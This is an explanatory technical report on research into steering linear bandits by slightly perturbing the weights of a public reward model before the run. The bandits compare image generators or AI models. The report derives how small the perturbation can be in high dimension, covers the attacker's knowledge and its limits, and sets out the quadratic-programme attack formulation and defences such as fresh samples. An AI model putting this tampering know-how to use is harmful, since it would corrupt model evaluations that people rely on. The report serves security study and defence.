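# Steering linear bandits with small changes to the reward model, and why high dimension makes it easier

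## Bandits, linear reward models and the attacker's position

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options whose rewards are uncertain. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. It has to split its rounds between arms it knows little about and the arm that has given the best rewards so far. Common applications are online recommendation, pricing and adaptive clinical trials.

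More recently, researchers have used bandits to compare AI models, where the reward often comes from another model that scores each output. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, ICLR 2026) shows that a small, well-chosen change to the scoring model before the comparison begins can redirect the bandit's choices. Under stated conditions, the change needed gets smaller as the number of input features grows.

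### Comparing image generators from logged images

Suppose a design studio wants to know which of three image generators, A, B and C, makes the best pictures. It has a folder of images from each one (the logged data) and a program that scores any image (the reward model). Each generator is an arm. In each round, the bandit algorithm picks a generator, takes the next unused image from that generator's folder and scores it. The number of rounds is the horizon, T. For each arm, the bandit stores N, the number of images scored so far, and their mean score. Each folder has a fixed order, so the fourth time the bandit picks B, it gets B's fourth image, regardless of the round.

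Hosseini and colleagues built their test on real images similarly. They took five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Kandinsky 3, drew 30 prompts from the public collection GenAI-Bench, and generated images for each prompt with random seeds from 1 to 100.

The studio could score every image it holds and compare the averages. Hosseini and colleagues consider another use of logged data, in which practitioners replay the same images to compare selection rules or tune their settings without paying for new images. They also warn that, even without an attacker, people who try many scoring metrics on the same logged images can end up fitting the metric to those images.

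Regret measures how well a bandit does by taking the total reward the best arm would have earned on average over the T rounds and subtracting what the chosen arms earn on average. Suppose the true average scores are 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.40 for C. The score gap g is the amount by which the best arm's average exceeds another arm's, so it is 0.05 for B and 0.20 for C. If a bandit picks A 8 times, B 7 times and C 5 times, its regret is 7 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.35.

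Researchers use bandits to compare generative models. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2024) treats text-to-image models as arms and takes the reward from CLIPScore, a public measure of how well an image fits its prompt. The models' average scores were close. On prompts about cars, Stable Diffusion v1.5 averaged 36.10 and PixArt-α averaged 35.68; on prompts about dogs, they averaged 36.37 and 37.24.

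*Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (Rezaei, Farnia and Li, 2024) also treats each generator as an arm, but its algorithm, Mixture-UCB, searches for the best mixture of generators. Several of its scores measure the variety of a whole collection of images, or the collection's distance from a reference set. These scores depend on pairs of images, so a single image has no reward of its own. Mixture-UCB reduces to an ordinary bandit only when the pairwise term is zero.

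Hosseini and colleagues cite both lines of work as examples of the setting they attack. PAK-UCB fits it better than Mixture-UCB, but neither fits exactly, because both algorithms request new samples as they run.

The practice has continued into 2026. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) treats model evaluation as a search for the best arm, and in the *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) an arm is a combination of language models inside an agent. Pulling an arm in AgentOpt means running the combination on one test item and scoring the result, which does not require a learned scorer. Bandit-based evaluation therefore has the vulnerability that Hosseini and colleagues describe only where the reward comes from a model whose weights an outsider could have altered.

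### Three selection rules

The simplest rule would be to pick the arm with the highest running mean every time. Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2026), in *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection*, explain why that fails in the classical problem: a few lucky scores early on can lock the learner onto a mediocre arm, and since it stops sampling the others it never discovers the mistake. (They also find that the greedy rule works well when the score rewards variety, because such a score keeps several generators in play.)

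**UCB**, for upper confidence bound, deals with this by adding a bonus to arms with few samples. It tries each arm once. After t rounds it gives arm i the score

mean of arm i + √(2 log t / Nᵢ),

with the natural logarithm, and picks the highest. In the analysis by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, the bonus is related to the width of a confidence interval: the arm's true average very probably lies below the sum. The bonus shrinks as the bandit samples the arm and creeps up, slowly, while the bandit ignores it.

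After 20 rounds, the studio has 8 images from A, 7 from B and 5 from C, with running means of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40. The bonuses are 0.865, 0.925 and 1.095, which give UCB scores of 1.485, 1.475 and 1.495. UCB picks C, the worst of the three, because C has supplied the fewest images and so has the largest bonus. At this stage the bonus outweighs the mean, and the three scores are within 0.02 of one another. UCB tends to produce such near-ties because each time it chooses the leading arm, that arm's bonus falls.

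Auer and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1, UCB's expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This bound is informative only for long runs. With the studio's gaps and a horizon of 100 rounds, it is roughly 920, while the worst possible regret, from picking C every time, is 20. UCB may still do well over 100 rounds, a horizon that Hosseini and colleagues use in many of their experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee it. On a scorer with a wider scale, the same bonus is smaller relative to the rewards, so the bandit explores less.

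**Explore-then-commit** (ETC) samples every arm a set number of times, then commits to the arm with the highest running mean for all remaining rounds. Hosseini and colleagues sample each arm five times, so with three generators ETC commits after round 15 and cannot switch afterwards.

**ε-greedy** picks a random arm with probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest running mean. Hosseini and colleagues start ε at 0.1 and decay it to a minimum of 0.01.

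The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives regret bounds for suitably tuned versions of ETC and ε-greedy that grow roughly as T to the power 2/3, much faster than a logarithm. For predicting a bandit's choices, though, randomness matters more than regret. Once the logged data and the weights are fixed, UCB always makes the same choices (given a rule for ties), and so does ETC if it explores in a set order. The choices of ε-greedy also depend on its random draws, so predicting them exactly would require knowing those draws.

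### Rewards from a linear model

A reward model turns a sample x into a number, called its score. In the linear case, x is a list of d features, where d is the dimension, and the model has a list w of weights, one per feature. The score w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.

With three features, let the weights be w = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). An image with features (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) scores 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.61. A second image, with features (0.4, 0.9, 0.6), scores 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.56, so the first image ranks higher.

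Adding the weight perturbation δ = (−0.1, 0.1, 0) moves a little weight from the first feature to the second. The new weights are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the scores become 0.56 and 0.61. The order has flipped although neither image has changed. Each score changed by δ·x, which is −0.05 for the first image and +0.05 for the second.

The mean of several scores equals the score of the mean feature vector. For example, the two images' feature vectors average to (0.6, 0.6, 0.55), which scores 0.585 under the original weights, halfway between 0.61 and 0.56. A running mean under a linear model is therefore w·(average of the samples seen so far), and a perturbation δ shifts it by δ·(the same average).

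The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the δ above it is √0.02, or about 0.14. The maximum norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign, which is 0.1. Since w has length 0.62, this δ is nearly a quarter as long as the weights it alters, which is too large to call small. In high dimension the two norms can differ greatly. A change of 0.01 to each of 10,000 weights has a maximum norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of 1.

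The proofs also use the covariance of an arm's samples, a d × d table that records how much each feature varies from sample to sample and how much each pair of features varies together.

Some public scorers are linear. LAION, an organisation that releases open datasets and models, describes its first aesthetic predictor as a linear estimator on top of CLIP, a network that converts an image or a text into a vector of features. CLIPScore is nearly linear. Hu and colleagues define it as 100 times the cosine between the image's vector and the prompt's vector, with a floor at zero. Both vectors have length 1, so for a fixed prompt, the score above the floor is w·x, where x is the image's vector and w is 100 times the prompt's vector. Many other scorers are not linear. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PickScore as a version of CLIP fine-tuned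 on human preferences, and ImageReward as a network that combines image and text features through attention layers.

### Two settings that share the word "linear"

In the studio's case, the weights exist before the first round. The bandit does not observe w or the features. It averages the scores it receives for each arm, and would run the same way if they came from a human judge. Only the scorer is linear. Hosseini and colleagues study this setting.

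*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes LinUCB, a standard algorithm for linear contextual bandits. Before each choice, the learner observes a feature vector for every arm, describing for instance the reader and the article. It assumes that the expected payoff is linear in those features, with unknown weights that it estimates by regressing past payoffs on past features. The basic version fits a separate regression for each arm. The learner then computes each arm's predicted payoff, adds a bonus that is large when the feature vector points in a direction the arm's past data hardly cover, and picks the arm with the highest total. It then adds the observed payoff to that arm's regression data.

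The two settings differ in when the features arrive. An image from a generator exists only after the bandit has chosen the generator, while a context is available before the choice and informs it. The settings also differ in how an attacker can change the weights. A fixed reward model is a file that someone can edit before the run, but LinUCB learns its weights from data, so an attacker has to change them through that data. A result about how small δ can be with a fixed reward model therefore does not, by itself, apply to LinUCB.

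PAK-UCB uses both a fixed public scorer that rates each image and a set of weights that it estimates for each generator to predict the score from the prompt before any image exists. Someone who altered the scorer would affect those estimates only indirectly, by distorting the rewards used in the regression.

### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker in Hosseini and colleagues' paper knows the weights w, every logged sample in the order in which the bandit will receive it, and the selection rule, and so can simulate the whole run in advance. The attacker can replace w with w+δ once, before round one, but cannot alter a sample or interfere while the bandit runs. The aim is to find the δ with the smallest Euclidean norm that does a given amount of damage, such as keeping the number of times the bandit picks the best arm below some threshold. In the strongest version, the attacker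 uses δ to dictate the arm chosen in every round.

In most earlier work, the attacker acts while the bandit is running. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the attacker sits between the environment and the learner and subtracts a chosen amount from each reward before the learner sees it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of attack on linear contextual bandits: on rewards, on contexts and on actions. The discussion of learned weights covers how much each can achieve. The table compares these attacks with the attack on the reward model.

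| What the attacker changes | When | What the attacker leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, one by one | Usually during the run, as each reward arrives | The samples or contexts, and the learner's choice |
| Contexts, the features the learner observes | During the run, before the choice | The reward attached to the context |
| Actions, by substituting another arm for the chosen one | During the run, after the choice | The reward each arm pays |
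| Weights of the reward model | Once, before the run | The samples, the selection rule and the run itself |

Hosseini and colleagues say that no earlier research had considered an attack on the reward model before training. Their attack is new because it changes a set of weights instead of a list of rewards. Its timing is not new, since Liu and Shroff had already formulated offline attacks on rewards as convex optimisation problems in 2019, according to *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), a later paper on bandit attacks.

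They also argue that their weight attacker is more realistic than a reward attacker, because a reward attacker must be active on the private server where the bandit runs, while a weight attacker only has to tamper with a public model that an unsuspecting user later downloads. (Whether a tampered file would reach that user depends on how people distribute and check models.) The weight attacker does seem to need less access, but the argument seems to understate how much that attacker must know. A reward attacker can respond to rewards as they arrive, but a weight attacker needs the exact samples, in order, beforehand. Getting them is conceivable for logged data like those in the ICLR paper, because the prompts came from a public collection and the seeds ran from 1 to 100, so an outsider with the same generators could in principle produce the same images. This reasoning doesn't extend to a studio's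 private folder or to any comparison that generates its images after the download.

The reward attacker can lower the reward in round 40 and leave round 41 untouched, but the weight attacker can't target rounds separately. A weight perturbation δ adds δ·x to the score of every arm in every round, so a δ that gives the desired result in one comparison may give the wrong result in the next. This is less of a constraint when the model has many weights. With three weights, the attacker has three numbers to adjust and perhaps a hundred rounds to control, whereas with 10,000 weights there are far more numbers than rounds.

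## Why the change needed shrinks as dimension grows

Having more weights than rounds makes it plausible that some δ produces the choices the attacker wants, but it doesn't explain why that δ can be small. Comparing two arms is enough to show why. Two sets of images can have very different features but similar scores, and the large difference in features lets an attacker reverse which set scores higher with only a small change to the weights.

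Hosseini and colleagues do not calculate how long δ must be for a single comparison, although their attack on explore-then-commit reduces to one. The derivation and figures below are this report's own calculations from their assumptions. Published results are credited by name.

### One comparison between two arms

Suppose the studio's bandit has scored m images from the best generator, A, and m from a rival, B, and is about to commit to the one with the higher running mean. Let D be the average feature vector of B's images minus that of A's. Because the score is linear, B's running mean minus A's is w·D. When A leads, w·D is negative and its size is A's lead on these images. Assume for now that this lead equals the true score gap g, so w·D = −g.

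With the altered weights, the difference becomes

(w + δ)·D = −g + δ·D.

B ties when δ·D = g, so the attacker needs δ·D to exceed g, even if only by a tiny margin.

Many vectors satisfy that condition. Write ‖δ‖ for the Euclidean norm of δ. The dot product δ·D equals ‖δ‖ times ‖D‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, so a δ of a given length achieves the most when it points in the same direction as D. The shortest δ that works is

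δ = g D / ‖D‖², and its norm is g / ‖D‖.

In the earlier example of two images with three features, the scores were 0.61 and 0.56, so g = 0.05. Subtracting the first image's features from the second's gives D = (−0.4, 0.6, 0.1), which has length 0.73. The formula then gives 0.05 / 0.73, or 0.069, as the norm of the shortest δ that makes the scores equal. The δ in that example had norm 0.14, about twice as large, partly because it put the second image ahead by 0.05.

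### Sampling noise makes D longer

D is the difference between the generators' true average feature vectors, μ_B − μ_A, plus sampling noise, because the average of five images will not exactly equal the generator's true mean in any feature.

If a feature has variance σ², its average over m samples has variance σ²/m. In the squared length of D, the noise from all the features adds up. The expected squared distance between an arm's sample average and its true mean is the arm's total variance divided by m, where the total variance is the sum of the variances of all its features. Mathematicians call this sum the trace of the covariance. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) derives the identity in a few lines, and it holds for any distribution that has a mean and a covariance, as the survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*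 (2019) points out. D contains the noise of both arms, so

expected ‖D‖² = ‖μ_B − μ_A‖² + (total variance of A + total variance of B) / m.

When the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the covariance is the identity matrix. The total variance of each arm is then d, and the last term is 2d/m.

Hosseini and colleagues prove their theorem on the size of the perturbation assuming identity covariance, with the weights w and each arm's mean vector having length 1. The best arm's mean scores 1 and every other arm's mean scores 0, so g = 1. Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only if they are equal, so the best arm's mean is w. Every other arm's mean scores 0, so it is at right angles to w, and ‖μ_B − μ_A‖² = 2. The scores of images from one generator have a standard deviation of 1, which is the same size as the gap.

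With five images per arm, the expected ‖D‖² is 2 + 0.4d. The table uses this value for ‖D‖² and gives the resulting perturbations.

| Features (d) | Expected ‖D‖² | Norm of the shortest δ | Largest change to one weight | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 42 | 0.15 | 0.042 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 402 | 0.050 | 0.0053 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 4,002 | 0.016 | 0.00063 | 0.010 |

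The weights have length 1, so the norm in the third column is also the change as a fraction of their length. With 10 features the attacker has to change the weights by 41% of their length, and with 10,000 features by 1.6%. Once the noise term dominates, the norm is close to g√(m/2d), so multiplying the number of features by ten shrinks δ by a factor of about 3.2.

At d = 1,000, each feature contributes about 0.001 to the shift of 1 that the attacker needs. No contribution is negative, because each entry of δ has the same sign as the matching entry of D. δ lowers A's running mean from 1 to about 0.5 and raises B's from 0 to about 0.5. A third generator with a mean score of 0 stays near 0, so a δ aimed at one rival usually makes that rival the winner.

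The same δ is almost at right angles to w and turns the weight vector by less than 3 degrees, compared with 24 degrees at d = 10. Hosseini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from data. They plotted attack vectors for 1,000 features in three dimensions and saw that the vectors did not simply point opposite to w. They infer that the attack is subtle and hard for the bandit to detect. However, the bandit receives only scores, so the direction of δ is weak evidence of what it could detect.

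The first of the table's two simplifications is to set A's observed lead equal to the true gap. With five images per arm, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.63 around its average of 1, whatever the dimension. At d = 1,000, the perturbation needed therefore has a norm between 0.018 and 0.081 in about two-thirds of cases. In about 6% of cases, B is ahead by chance and the attacker needs no perturbation.

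The second assumption is that ‖D‖² equals its expected value, which is much safer in high dimension. For normally distributed data, *On the estimation of the mean of a random vector* (2016) gives an upper limit on how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true mean. With five samples and 1,000 features of variance 1, the typical distance is 14.1, and with 99% probability it is at most 15.5. The lower limit matters more for the attack, because a shorter D requires a larger change to the reward model. A direct calculation shows that the distance is at least 13.4, also with 99% probability.

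### The bandit's estimates do not get worse

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the effect to small errors that add up across many features, making the mean of a high-dimensional vector hard to estimate. They describe a bandit as repeatedly estimating the means of several high-dimensional distributions, and conclude that its estimates are unstable when each arm has far fewer samples than there are features.

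The errors accumulate, but the bandit averages scores instead of estimating a mean vector. The average of five scores has a standard error of 0.45 whether the images have 10 features or 10,000. Under these assumptions, high dimension doesn't make the bandit perform worse without an attacker. Nearly all the noise in D is orthogonal to w, so it affects the scores only after someone tilts the weights towards it.

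The survey on heavy-tailed distributions distinguishes total variance from the largest variance in any one direction. A covariance matrix has d eigenvalues, which are the variances along d perpendicular directions and add up to the total variance. The variance of a score under weights of length 1 can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, which may be far smaller than the total. The bandit's own error depends on the largest eigenvalue, while the attacker's opportunity to steer the bandit depends on the total variance. With identity covariance, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the total variance is d.

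### The largest change to a single weight

As d grows, the maximum norm of the weight change falls faster than its Euclidean norm. The change to weight j is g times the jth entry of D, divided by ‖D‖². A typical entry of D stays about the same size, but ‖D‖² grows in proportion to d, so a typical weight change falls as 1/d.

The largest weight change is a few times the typical one. If the entries of D behave like independent normal draws, as assumed in the table, the largest is about 2.7 times the typical size with 100 features and 4.0 times with 10,000. This multiple grows roughly as the square root of log d, so the largest weight change falls as 1/d, up to a logarithmic factor.

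Part of this decline comes from fixing the length of the weight vector at 1, which makes a typical weight shrink as 1/√d. The largest change is 42% of a typical weight at d = 100, 17% at d = 1,000 and 6% at d = 10,000. This ratio still falls, but at a rate closer to that of the Euclidean norm.

To minimize the largest change to any one weight, an attacker would choose a different δ that changes every weight by the same amount, with the sign of each change taken from D. At d = 1,000 that amount is 0.0020, while the largest change in the shortest δ is 0.0053. The equal-change δ has a Euclidean norm of 0.063, compared with 0.050 for the shortest δ.

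### The same δ on fresh images

The δ for 1,000 features reverses the order of A and B on ten logged images, five from each generator. Averaged over all the images the two generators could produce, however, it shifts the score difference by only δ·(μ_B − μ_A), which is about 2/402, or 0.005, so the true gap falls from 1 to 0.995.

If the studio drew five new images from each generator, δ would shift the comparison by 0.005, give or take 0.03. Reversing the comparison takes a shift of about 1, so the winner would almost always be the same under the altered weights as under the original ones.

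To reverse the true order, δ·(μ_B − μ_A) would have to reach g. The shortest δ that does this has norm g/‖μ_B − μ_A‖, which is about 0.71 under these assumptions. This norm doesn't depend on dimension, because the true means contain no sampling noise. At d = 1,000, changing which generator has the higher true mean score takes a perturbation 14 times as long as changing which one scores higher on the logged images.

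As δ gets shorter, it also depends more on the exact samples. With 10 features, the attack on the logged images shifts the true gap by 0.33, a third of what the attacker would need to reverse it. With 100 features the shift is 0.05, and with 10,000 it is 0.0005. This is similar to overfitting, because the attacker has 1,000 weights to adjust and only ten images to fit. A solution that fits those ten need not work on others, so fresh data is a natural defence.

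More logged images make the attack harder for the same reason. With 1,000 features and 500 images per arm, the expected ‖D‖² is 6 and the change needed has norm 0.41, the same as with 10 features and five images. Once noise dominates D, the number of features per logged image matters more than the number of features alone. As the number of images per arm (m) grows, the norm of the change needed approaches 0.71.

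### Random changes to the weights

A δ in a random direction is as likely to help A as B. Even when it helps B, most of its length doesn't affect the gap, because a random vector spreads its length over all d dimensions and only the component along D changes the gap. |δ·D| is typically about ‖δ‖‖D‖/√d, so a random δ needs a norm of about g√d/‖D‖ to close the gap, which is √d times the norm of the shortest δ that does so.

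At d = 1,000, this length is about 1.6, which is longer than the weight vector itself. It is about 1.3 at d = 10, 1.5 at d = 100 and 1.6 at d = 10,000. Adding features does not reduce it, because the growth of √d offsets the growth of ‖D‖, so high dimension helps only someone who knows D.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the corresponding result for changed inputs to classifiers that choose the class with the highest linear score. With high probability, moving the input in a random direction until its class changes takes about √d times the distance needed in the best direction. The constants in their bound are loose for a single random direction, so √d is only the order of magnitude of the ratio. The geometry is the same when the weights move and D stays fixed.

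They also proved a result for cases in between, where an attacker can look for the best change within a random k-dimensional subspace. The attacker then needs √(d/k) times the minimum change. If k is 1% of d, that is only ten times the minimum, so even a little control over the direction greatly reduces the change needed. For a reward model, this corresponds to an attacker who can alter only some of the weights. With 10,000 features and 100 weights open to change, the norm needed rises from 0.016 to about 0.16, the same as for a model with about 100 features.

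### The dimension and random-noise experiments

Hosseini and colleagues measured the effect of dimension on UCB with three arms and 100 rounds, varying only the number of features. As the number of features grew, both the Euclidean and the maximum norm of the perturbation fell rapidly, while the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%. The researchers plot the decline but do not state its rate.

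The online score-aware attack adds a condition only when the best arm is about to be chosen. Its perturbation was slightly longer than the optimal one in low dimension, and the difference shrank as the dimension grew.

These results agree with the formula on the direction of the effect, but they can't confirm the figures in the table. A UCB run of 100 rounds contains many comparisons, each with its own D and each affected by the exploration bonus, and more conditions generally require a longer δ. In two other experiments with 1,000 features, against bandit algorithms designed to withstand corrupted rewards, the perturbations had norms of about 0.2 and 0.3, four to six times the 0.050 needed for a single comparison.

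The explore-then-commit tests, which use five samples per arm and have a single condition to satisfy, are closer to the calculation. The paper reports an ASR of 100% for three and five arms, with both 1,000 and 10,000 features, but does not give the norms.

The paper never defines ASR. It could be the share of runs in which the attack succeeds, or the share of rounds within a run in which the bandit does what the attacker wants. The experiment on real images suggests the second. The paper reports that a randomly chosen prompt has about an 80% probability of an ASR between 90% and 100%. UCB makes the same choices every time it runs on the same images and weights, so a value such as 93% for a single prompt is most naturally read as a share of rounds.

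Their random-noise experiment supports the same conclusion. With no perturbation, the ASR was about 25%. If ASR is the share of rounds in which the bandit doesn't choose the best arm, we would expect a figure above zero, because UCB's bonus regularly leads it to choose weaker arms. If success meant following a prescribed sequence of choices for the whole run, an unaltered model would almost never succeed. The evidence that ASR counts rounds is indirect, however, so intermediate values are hard to interpret.

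On either reading, the baseline for that experiment is 25%, not zero. Increasing the Euclidean norm of random noise added to the weights barely changed the ASR over what Hosseini and colleagues call a wide range. They do not state the number of arms or features.

The calculation implies a nearly flat line as long as the noise is short compared with w. In the comparison with five images per arm and 1,000 features, B wins by luck about 6% of the time under the original weights. A random δ of norm 0.05 leaves this figure at about 6%. It rises to 13% at norm 1, the same length as w, and to 38% at norm 5, because a long random vector makes every score noisier. Very large random changes should therefore damage the bandit by making the scorer less accurate, but they don't let anyone choose the winner.

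### The older result about changed inputs

Earlier research found that high dimension can make linear models easy to manipulate by changing the input rather than the weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers an attacker who can change each feature of an input by at most ε. The attacker raises a linear score most by adding ε to features with positive weights and subtracting ε from those with negative weights. The score then rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights average 0.1 in absolute value and ε is 0.01, the score rises by 1 with 1,000 features and by 10 with 10,000.

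"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports results for a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, using pixel values between 0 and 1. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the images altered with ε = 0.25. Random noise was a poor substitute for a targeted change. In one neural network, training on images with random noise left the error rate on adversarial images at 86% or more, whereas training on adversarial images reduced it from 89.4% to 17.9%.

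The same arithmetic applies to changes in the weights because w·x is symmetric in w and x. If an attacker can change each weight by at most ε, the difference between two running means can move by up to ε‖D‖₁. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a Euclidean condition for inputs, under which small adversarial changes to x are possible when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. For changes to a weight vector of length 1, the corresponding condition is that |w·D| must be much smaller than ‖D‖.

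In the older result, the long vector is the weight vector, which is part of the model and whose length doesn't depend on the amount of data. Here it is D, which is long mostly because of sampling noise and gets shorter as the bandit collects more samples. Changing an input, as in the older result, affects only that input's score, whereas changing the weights affects the score of every sample.

Not everyone accepted the argument about inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that when extra features resemble the existing ones, the original score w·x grows with dimension just as fast as the shift does, so their ratio stays constant. To test this, they enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise. The number of features rose more than fiftyfold, yet the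 changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible. (For deep networks there is a further objection: *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly non-linear in the very directions that such attacks use.)

Tanay and Griffin's point about ratios also applies to weights. The norm g/‖D‖ shrinks only if ‖D‖ grows faster than the gap g, which happens in the table because g is 1 in every row.

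### Total variance, not the number of features

Suppose instead that every new feature helps to separate the two generators. Let their true means differ by 0.1 in each feature, with variance 1 per feature and weights of length 1 that point along the difference between the means. The gap is then 0.1√d, and with five images per arm the expected ‖D‖² is 0.41d. Both g and ‖D‖ grow as √d, so the norm of the shortest δ stays at 0.16 and adding features does not help the attacker.

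Adding features that do not vary also does not help the attacker. If an image has 10,000 features and only 100 of them change, D is as long as it would be with 100 features, so the norm is 0.15 instead of 0.016. The same happens more gradually when each new feature varies less than the one before. If the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, their sum never exceeds 1.65. With the means and the gap from the table, the norm then stays above 0.61 however many features there are.

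The effect therefore requires the total variance to grow relative to the squared gap, while the length of w stays fixed and the number of images per arm doesn't grow just as fast. The number of features is a reliable guide only when each new feature adds a similar amount of variation that is irrelevant to the score. Total variance also determines only the average of ‖D‖². If most of the variance lies in a single direction, the length of D can vary greatly between sets of images, so the attacker can't rely on D being long.

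Image models commonly scale every input to length 1. The average of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1, so D has length at most 2 and the norm of δ is at least g/2. If the gap g stays the same as features are added, increasing the dimension can't bring the norm of δ below this bound.

But rescaling each image in the table's data does not alone protect a bandit whose scores come from a linear model, because the gap shrinks along with D. At d = 1,000, both become about 32 times smaller, so the shortest δ still has norm 0.050.

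A small δ can also result from two generators having nearly equal scores. In CLIPScore, image vectors have length 1 and the weight vector has length 100. If two generators differed on a single prompt by 0.42, the average gap on Hu and colleagues' prompts about cars, the shortest δ would have a norm of at least 0.21, or 0.2% of the length of the weights. If D had length 0.4, a more realistic value for pictures of the same thing, the shortest δ would be about 1% of the length of the weights. Either change would be just as small in a model with fewer features if the gap and the length of D were the same.

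## How a wanted sequence of choices becomes an optimisation problem

Settling one comparison in the attacker's favour takes a δ of norm g/‖D‖, but over a whole UCB run the same δ has to settle every comparison that way. Hosseini and colleagues write each comparison as an inequality and look for the δ with the smallest norm that satisfies all the inequalities.

### One comparison as a linear inequality

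Suppose the attacker wants UCB to pick arm a over arm b after t rounds. Let S_a and S_b be the average feature vectors of the samples the two arms have returned so far, and let N_a and N_b be the numbers of samples. Under the altered weights, a has the higher UCB score when

(w + δ)·S_a + √(2 log t / N_a) > (w + δ)·S_b + √(2 log t / N_b).

The bonuses contain only t and the counts, so δ does not affect them. Writing D for S_a − S_b and moving everything without δ to the right gives

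δ·D > −w·D + √(2 log t) × (1/√N_b − 1/√N_a).

The left side is linear in δ because it multiplies each entry of δ by a known number and adds the results. The right side is a single number, the threshold. Its first term is b's lead under the original weights, and its second is b's advantage in the bonus, which is positive when b has fewer samples than a.

The inequality is linear only because the attacker treats the counts as known. The counts determine the bonuses and, because each folder has a fixed order, which samples enter the averages. An attacker who assumes that B has supplied four images when it has supplied three will have the wrong D and the wrong threshold. But the counts depend on the bandit's earlier choices, which δ changes. Hosseini and colleagues solve this by first fixing a sequence of arms, then calculating the counts from it.

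### Two arms and four rounds

Suppose there are two generators, A and B, and each image has three features. The weights are w = (1, 0, 0), so an image's score is its first feature. UCB tries A in round 1 and B in round 2. With the original weights, it picks A in round 3 because A's score is 0.2 higher and the bonuses are equal. The attacker wants UCB to pick B in rounds 3 and 4.

| Image | Features | Original score | Score after the attack |
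|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| B's first | (0.4, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| B's second | (0.4, −1, 2) | 0.4 | 1.38 |

In round 3, each arm has one image. D is (−0.2, 1, 0) and the threshold is A's lead, so the condition is

−0.2δ₁ + δ₂ > 0.2.

By round 4, if the plan has worked, B has two images, with average features (0.4, 0, 1), and A still has one. D is (−0.2, 0, 1). A's lead is again 0.2, but A's bonus is now 1.482 and B's is 1.048, which adds 0.434 to the threshold:

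−0.2δ₁ + δ₃ > 0.634.

The shortest δ for round 4 alone is (−0.122, 0, 0.610), with norm 0.622. It shifts the round 3 comparison by only 0.024, so A would still win that round. The shortest δ that satisfies both conditions is (−0.154, 0.169, 0.603), with norm 0.645. It equals 0.169 times the D of round 3 plus 0.603 times the D of round 4. Adding a component at right angles to both D vectors would make δ longer without helping in either round.

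With exactly this δ, both rounds end in ties, so the attacker needs a small margin. The pseudocode in the ICLR paper requires every inequality to hold by at least 0.000001.

The plan is self-consistent because the round 3 inequality makes UCB pick B, so the counts in round 4 are the ones the attacker assumed. If UCB had picked A in round 3, the round 4 inequality would have described a state the bandit never reached.

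### The shortest δ that satisfies a list

Theorem 3.1 in the ICLR paper applies to any such list. With a linear reward model, all three of the paper's attack designs amount to minimising ‖δ‖² subject to δ·D exceeding its threshold for every comparison in the list. The proof repeats the rearrangement above for each comparison.

Mathematicians call this a quadratic programme, because the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares and the conditions are linear. It is also convex: if two perturbations satisfy the list, so does every point on the straight line between them. A solver therefore can't get stuck at a δ that is shorter than its neighbours but not the shortest overall. (Whether any δ satisfies the list depends mainly on the number of features.)

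*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) had already reduced an attack on past rewards to a quadratic programme. Its example is a news website that records readers' clicks by day and updates its bandit at night. The attacker edits the stored rewards before the update so that the bandit picks a target arm in the next round. Liu and Shroff derived such programmes for UCB and ε-greedy, and noted that the same reasoning covers explore-then-commit. They attribute the weakness to the running mean, because comparing running means produces linear conditions.

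Changing stored rewards is an easier problem than changing the weights, for two reasons. First, the attacker controls only the next round, and the log already records how often the bandit pulled each arm, so the counts are fixed and K−1 inequalities are enough. Second, the attacker can change each stored reward separately, so a solution always exists. An attacker who changes the weights has to control a whole run, in which each choice changes the counts used in the next comparison.

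Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each arm from the current posterior and picks the arm with the highest value, does not fit the linear form directly. Liu and Shroff replaced its exact condition with a stricter one that is easier to handle.

### Three lists of inequalities

UCB tries each arm once in the first K rounds regardless of the attack, so the **full-trajectory attack** specifies an arm only for each of the remaining T−K rounds. In each of those rounds, the specified arm must have a higher UCB score than each of the K−1 others, which gives (T−K)(K−1) inequalities.

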